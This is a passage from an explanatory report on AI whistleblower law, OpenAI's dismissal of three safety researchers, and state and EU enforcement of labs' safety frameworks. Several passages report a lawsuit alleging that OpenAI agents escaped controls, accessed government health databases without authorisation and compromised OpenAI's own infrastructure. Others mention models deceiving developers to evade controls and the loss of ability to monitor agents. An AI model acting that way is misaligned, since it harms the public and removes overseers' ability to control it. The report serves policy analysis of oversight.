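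A published whistleblowing policy doesn't show whether the system works. A lab could publish how many concerns its staff raised each year, how many it upheld, and how many people then complained of retaliation. AIWI's *AI Companies* finds no lab that reports outcomes. A year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the system, but a sudden fall in reports after a controversial dismissal would be informative.

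### California's law and the federal bill

A company can rewrite its own policy, so employees also need protection in law. California's statute SB 53 includes rules for AI whistleblowers. At the federal level there is only a bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
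|---|---|---|
| Workers | All employees for breaches of SB 53; only staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for other dangers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone obtain advanced AI |
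| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or over the problem | A regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress, or someone in the company with power over them or over the problem |
| Remedies | Include legal fees for an employee who wins in court | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs |

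Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, employees need only reasonable grounds for believing what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports (text on FindLaw). The federal bill would stop employers from using contracts to take away employees' rights, including by forcing them into private arbitration before they can seek relief.

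California's protections are fairly narrow. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the rules apply only to people whose employment contracts are governed by California law, and that it is unclear who counts as handling safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who spots a danger may not know whether the law protects them until a court decides.

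SB 53 does give staff a way to see whether anyone acted on a report. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). They must also send quarterly summaries to directors and officers. If a report accuses a director or officer, that person does not receive the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

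The federal bill is broader in most respects, but it has a gap when a lab breaks its own safety commitments. Suppose a researcher learns that her employer skipped a test its safety framework requires. In California, she can report this as a breach of SB 53 if the law requires her employer to follow that framework. Breaking a voluntary framework isn't in itself a breach of federal law, so under the bill she would probably have to argue that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a danger. Gitau and colleagues warn that the company could defend itself by citing any response, however cosmetic. They want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response and to protect people who report breaches of state AI laws.

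They also want the bill to cover people who work for outside evaluators. A METR researcher who finds that a lab has misreported a test result is neither the lab's employee nor its contractor, so the bill would not protect them from retaliation by the lab.

The remedies may be too small for this industry. An engineer on $300,000 who spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 in double back pay, plus interest, which is less than a third of what Kokotajlo risked. The bill doesn't mention equity, and the courts have not settled how to treat shares an employee has yet to earn, according to Gitau and colleagues. They propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be significant even for a large lab.

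Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Grassley also tried to speed the original bill through the Senate in late September. That bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

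### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies and gave their own accounts.

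| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

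Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him only verbally, without saying what he had done or when. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

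OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a statement in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI would not give details, because it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

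Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers' accounts may leave out some of OpenAI's grounds, and OpenAI has published no evidence for them. Wang's explanation accounts for her access to the inbox but doesn't settle whether she had a good reason to use it. Both sides may be partly right, since a company can find a real breach by someone it already wanted to remove. The federal bill allows for such cases by requiring an employee to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

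The bill might still not have helped Korbak or Balesni much, because neither it nor SB 53 lists outside evaluators among the people staff may tell. Korbak's internal warnings would more likely be protected, provided they described a danger or violation that the law covers.

An independent reviewer could settle much of the dispute by reading the researchers' messages to METR, the records of access to the inbox and the rules in force, and by checking how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. No findings from such a review appear to have become public by December 2026. Balesni has invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing, which it could do without publishing anything about them.

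### The effect on other staff

Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know what the person did. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to outside organisations. OpenAI disputed his description. His evidence is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, so it can't show how common the fear is.

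But staff have reason to be cautious. OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact and has not said publicly which message, if any, broke which rule. The safest course for an employee would be to avoid METR altogether, even when a conversation is allowed. OpenAI later required Apollo to report approaches from staff who aren't on an approved list, which gives employees another reason to keep quiet.

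Earlier cases may make OpenAI's assurances harder to believe. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither case proves retaliation, but employees can't investigate each dismissal before deciding whether to speak up.

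Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it has not. In November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though for a narrower project than METR had proposed. OpenAI could also reassure its staff by publishing a clear rule, with examples, on what they may tell an evaluator. That would be useful whoever is right about the dismissals.

### How far to rely on an insider

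Most employees see only part of a company. An employee may know that their own team skipped a test but not that another team ran it. People who described the shortage of computing power at Superalignment disagreed about when it began. Several accounts from different teams are therefore much stronger evidence than one, as long as the sources aren't all repeating the same rumour.

Motives can also distort an account. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or a disgruntled employee. The distinction matters less when the claim is specific. If a former engineer with a grudge says a monitor was off from 3 to 10 March, anyone with access to the logs can check. Employees who own shares in a lab can be biased in the other direction, because they may lose a great deal if a scandal reduces the lab's value.

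Some confidentiality rules protect the public as well as the company, because a leaked file might expose customers' private conversations or dangerous details that labs redact from their reports. An employee can often report a breach without disclosing such material, for example by saying that a named test was unfinished when the model went on sale. A regulator or an embedded evaluator can then look up the record.

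Anonymity protects a source but makes the claim harder to judge, because readers can't tell what the source was in a position to know. In a small safety team, the details that would make a report convincing may also identify who wrote it.

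## When can the law enforce a lab's own promises?

An employee who reports a skipped test needs someone who can make the company produce its records. Until recently, a lab that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since created three ways to enforce such promises. The law can require a lab to publish and follow a framework, require outside assessment, or punish the lab for misleading people about safety.

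| Law | Who is covered | What they must publish | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Large developers of frontier models | A safety framework; a report with each new model | The Attorney General, who can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same as in California | A new state office; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million for each later one |
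| Illinois' SB 315, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Large developers | Much the same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | An independent auditor every year; the Attorney General can sue | As in New York |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | AI auditors | Nothing from labs | The state's Government Operations Agency | Under SB 813, an auditor can lose its state designation |
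| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | A summary of training content; under the Code of Practice, summaries of safety documents where needed to deal with the risk | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the three states, a large developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains the revenue test as a way to single out well-resourced companies. But under this test, a start-up could train a model as capable as any of its rivals' and have only a few basic duties until its revenue grew.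 The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold (DLA Piper, 2025).

### Following a published framework

California's SB 53 made a voluntary practice compulsory. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights, use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

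SB 53 requires the lab to publish that report no later than the model's release, so outsiders could now show a breach by comparing two public dates. Google's promise had no deadline, so nobody could prove that the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro broke it.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty that applies even if a lab has broken only its own framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a misreading of one table in OpenAI's framework could therefore have been a breach of state law. Only the Attorney General can sue, so a watchdog that finds a violation has to persuade the state to act.

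Neither section gives the Attorney General a right to inspect a lab's files. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and labs must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. To get anything more, the state must use its general powers, such as subpoenas.

A lab can also rewrite its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. A lab could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply with this rule if it published its reasons.

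New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's framework duties are nearly identical to California's, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. The text published by the New York State Senate requires labs to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's law requires only that they describe their approach. The words "in detail" would give New York a better basis for rejecting vague descriptions.

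New York also has an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office charges the labs for its costs and can write rules, including new reporting requirements. Labs must tell it about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. They must also send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

However, the definition of an incident is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The attack on Hugging Face could probably have qualified only under the remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get round its controls and in doing so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met that test. The public would learn little in any case, because the reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information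 law and the office's annual summary, due from January 2028, must anonymise incidents.

The final New York law is weaker than the original bill. Morrison Foerster reports that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. The original bill would also have let the Attorney General see each lab's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

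For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of a year's sales. The total could be much larger if a court found many violations, but the penalty clauses don't specify how to count them. If a lab promised to keep a filter on and left it off for eleven months, that might be one violation, or more than 300 if each day counts separately.

### Submitting to outside assessment

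Early proposals for California's law included compulsory audits, but SB 53 left them out (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*). Illinois became the first state to require them when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

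The auditor then reports whether the lab has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. The report must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, assess the lab's internal controls, and name the people who did the audit. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Anthropic's own policy, by contrast, lets it keep the result of its outside compliance review private.

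The lab still chooses its auditor, and the state sees less than the auditor does. The Attorney General receives the redacted report and, on requesting access, still gets only a version with redactions. The lab must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if the state later investigates.

An audit that finds a breach doesn't stop a lab from releasing a model, and the auditor can't impose a fine. The Attorney General would have to sue the lab for the breach itself or for failing to get an audit. But the audit would give the Attorney General a signed document identifying the breach, which California's SB 53 doesn't provide.

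An Illinois audit is also only a compliance review, so a lab could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

California's approach to auditing is voluntary. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge market rates but must be free of control by the company they assess. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing any that do poor work or misrepresent their results. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, which the governor signed at the same time, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

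SB 813 doesn't require labs to hire one of these organisations, and the incentive to do so is mainly legal. If someone sues a lab over harm from its model, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That could persuade a cautious company to pay for a good audit, but a less cautious one might look for the easiest auditor on the list, so the state's power to remove auditors will matter a good deal.

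### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act depends less on what a lab chooses to promise. Whatever the company's own framework contains, Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed all three in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act but must show its compliance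 in another way.

Under the safety chapter, a company must write a framework, follow it, and give it to the AI Office. For each model, it must also send the Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The public may see only summaries, so the Office will usually know far more.

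The Commission's powers to get evidence are much stronger than those in the state laws. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and obtain access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission has begun with requests for information, the mildest of these powers, but a company can be fined just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

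The possible fines are also larger. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But the Commission gained these powers only in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

### Misleading statements about safety

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer follows its framework. New York and Illinois have the same ban. In all three states, a company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

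That defence might cover Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which rated a risk too low because the company had not yet discovered a gap in its biological filters. An honest mistake like this would probably not be an offence if Anthropic had reasonable grounds for the rating. The result would be different if managers had known about the gap when they published the report.

Older consumer laws also cover deceptive claims, and the Attorney General used one in the first major case. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

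The suit has two legal grounds. One is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with a community's safety or comfort. The other is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Press accounts of the suit mention no claim under SB 53.

The deception claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about its tests. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of promising strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The Attorney General's office counts the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. The office also alleges that agents gained unauthorised access to government databases of sensitive health information and compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

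OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and will keep working with the Attorney General. Other labs may have the same problem, but that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls. No court has yet tested the allegations.

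The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure test environments and to give up profits from the alleged practices. It is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would total $200,000. The total could be far higher if it counted misleading statements or the people they deceived. Even so, the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

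The case also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. The Attorney General opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The complaint, as The Vanguard USA quotes it from CyberScoop, describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which could reveal more than anything the company has published.

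The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices and compel companies to produce documents. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order against the practice and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

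### Attempts to override the states

Breaking a safety framework does not in itself violate federal law, so the strength of American enforcement depends mostly on whether state laws survive. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The proposal failed that July, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warned that the order could lead to federal opposition to New York's law. New York's governor still signed the original act days later, according to Jones Walker. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override one.

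Illinois then passed a stricter law in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in all of them. This is convincing for the framework duties, which are nearly the same in all three, but less so for audits, which only Illinois requires.

The Illinois law also lets a developer comply by meeting designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter and include independent audits. New York has a similar provision, but only for incident reports. The White House Accord is very unlikely to qualify in its September form because it is voluntary. These clauses can't protect the state laws if Congress expressly overrides them, but they give companies less reason to complain about having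 to satisfy two sets of rules.

### Do labs promise less when the law binds them?

A lab that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. Suppose one lab promises to finish its biological tests two weeks before every release, while another promises "appropriate testing". If both finish a week before release, only the first has broken the law in California.

SB 53 adds to this incentive. It allows a good-faith defence for misleading statements but not for failing to comply with a framework, so a precise promise about the future carries more legal risk for a company than an honest but mistaken claim about the past.

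The main answer to this objection is that the law requires a lab's framework to cover ten subjects, so a lab can't avoid a difficult topic such as internal use by leaving it out. A lab that weakens its framework must also publicly explain why. Some labs had barely covered internal use before, so the law could lead them to make more commitments.

California requires a lab to describe its approach to each subject but doesn't require the approach to be adequate. For example, a company could meet the requirement on outside assessment by writing that it consults third parties when it considers this useful, which commits it to almost nothing.

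The frameworks that labs have written for compliance give mixed evidence of the law's effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds manipulation and smaller disasters to the harms in its main framework, but covers internal models only in some cases. The law seems to have led OpenAI to address more kinds of harm in writing, but not to make firmer promises about them.

Anthropic separated its legal duties from its wider ambitions. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This lets Anthropic promise more in the voluntary policy without obviously exposing itself to a fine, but the state may be unable to enforce that policy, which is the better known of the two documents.

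That isn't certain, because the state laws define a framework broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy fits this definition too. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a lab says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could therefore still face a penalty.

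Little evidence so far suggests that the law has caused labs to withdraw promises. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, but it gave other reasons and had already been loosening the pledge. In April 2026, when the law already applied, Google made its framework clearer about reassessing new versions of its models. Because the penalties are so small, fear of a lawsuit and its publicity may influence wording more than the fines do.

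Labs still have an incentive to promise less, and it would grow if states raised their fines without also setting firmer minimum duties. The EU's approach is better in this respect because a company that promises little still has to reduce the risk. New York could move partway towards it without a new law. Its office can add reporting requirements from January 2027, and could start by requiring every lab to state which version of a model it tested and on what date.
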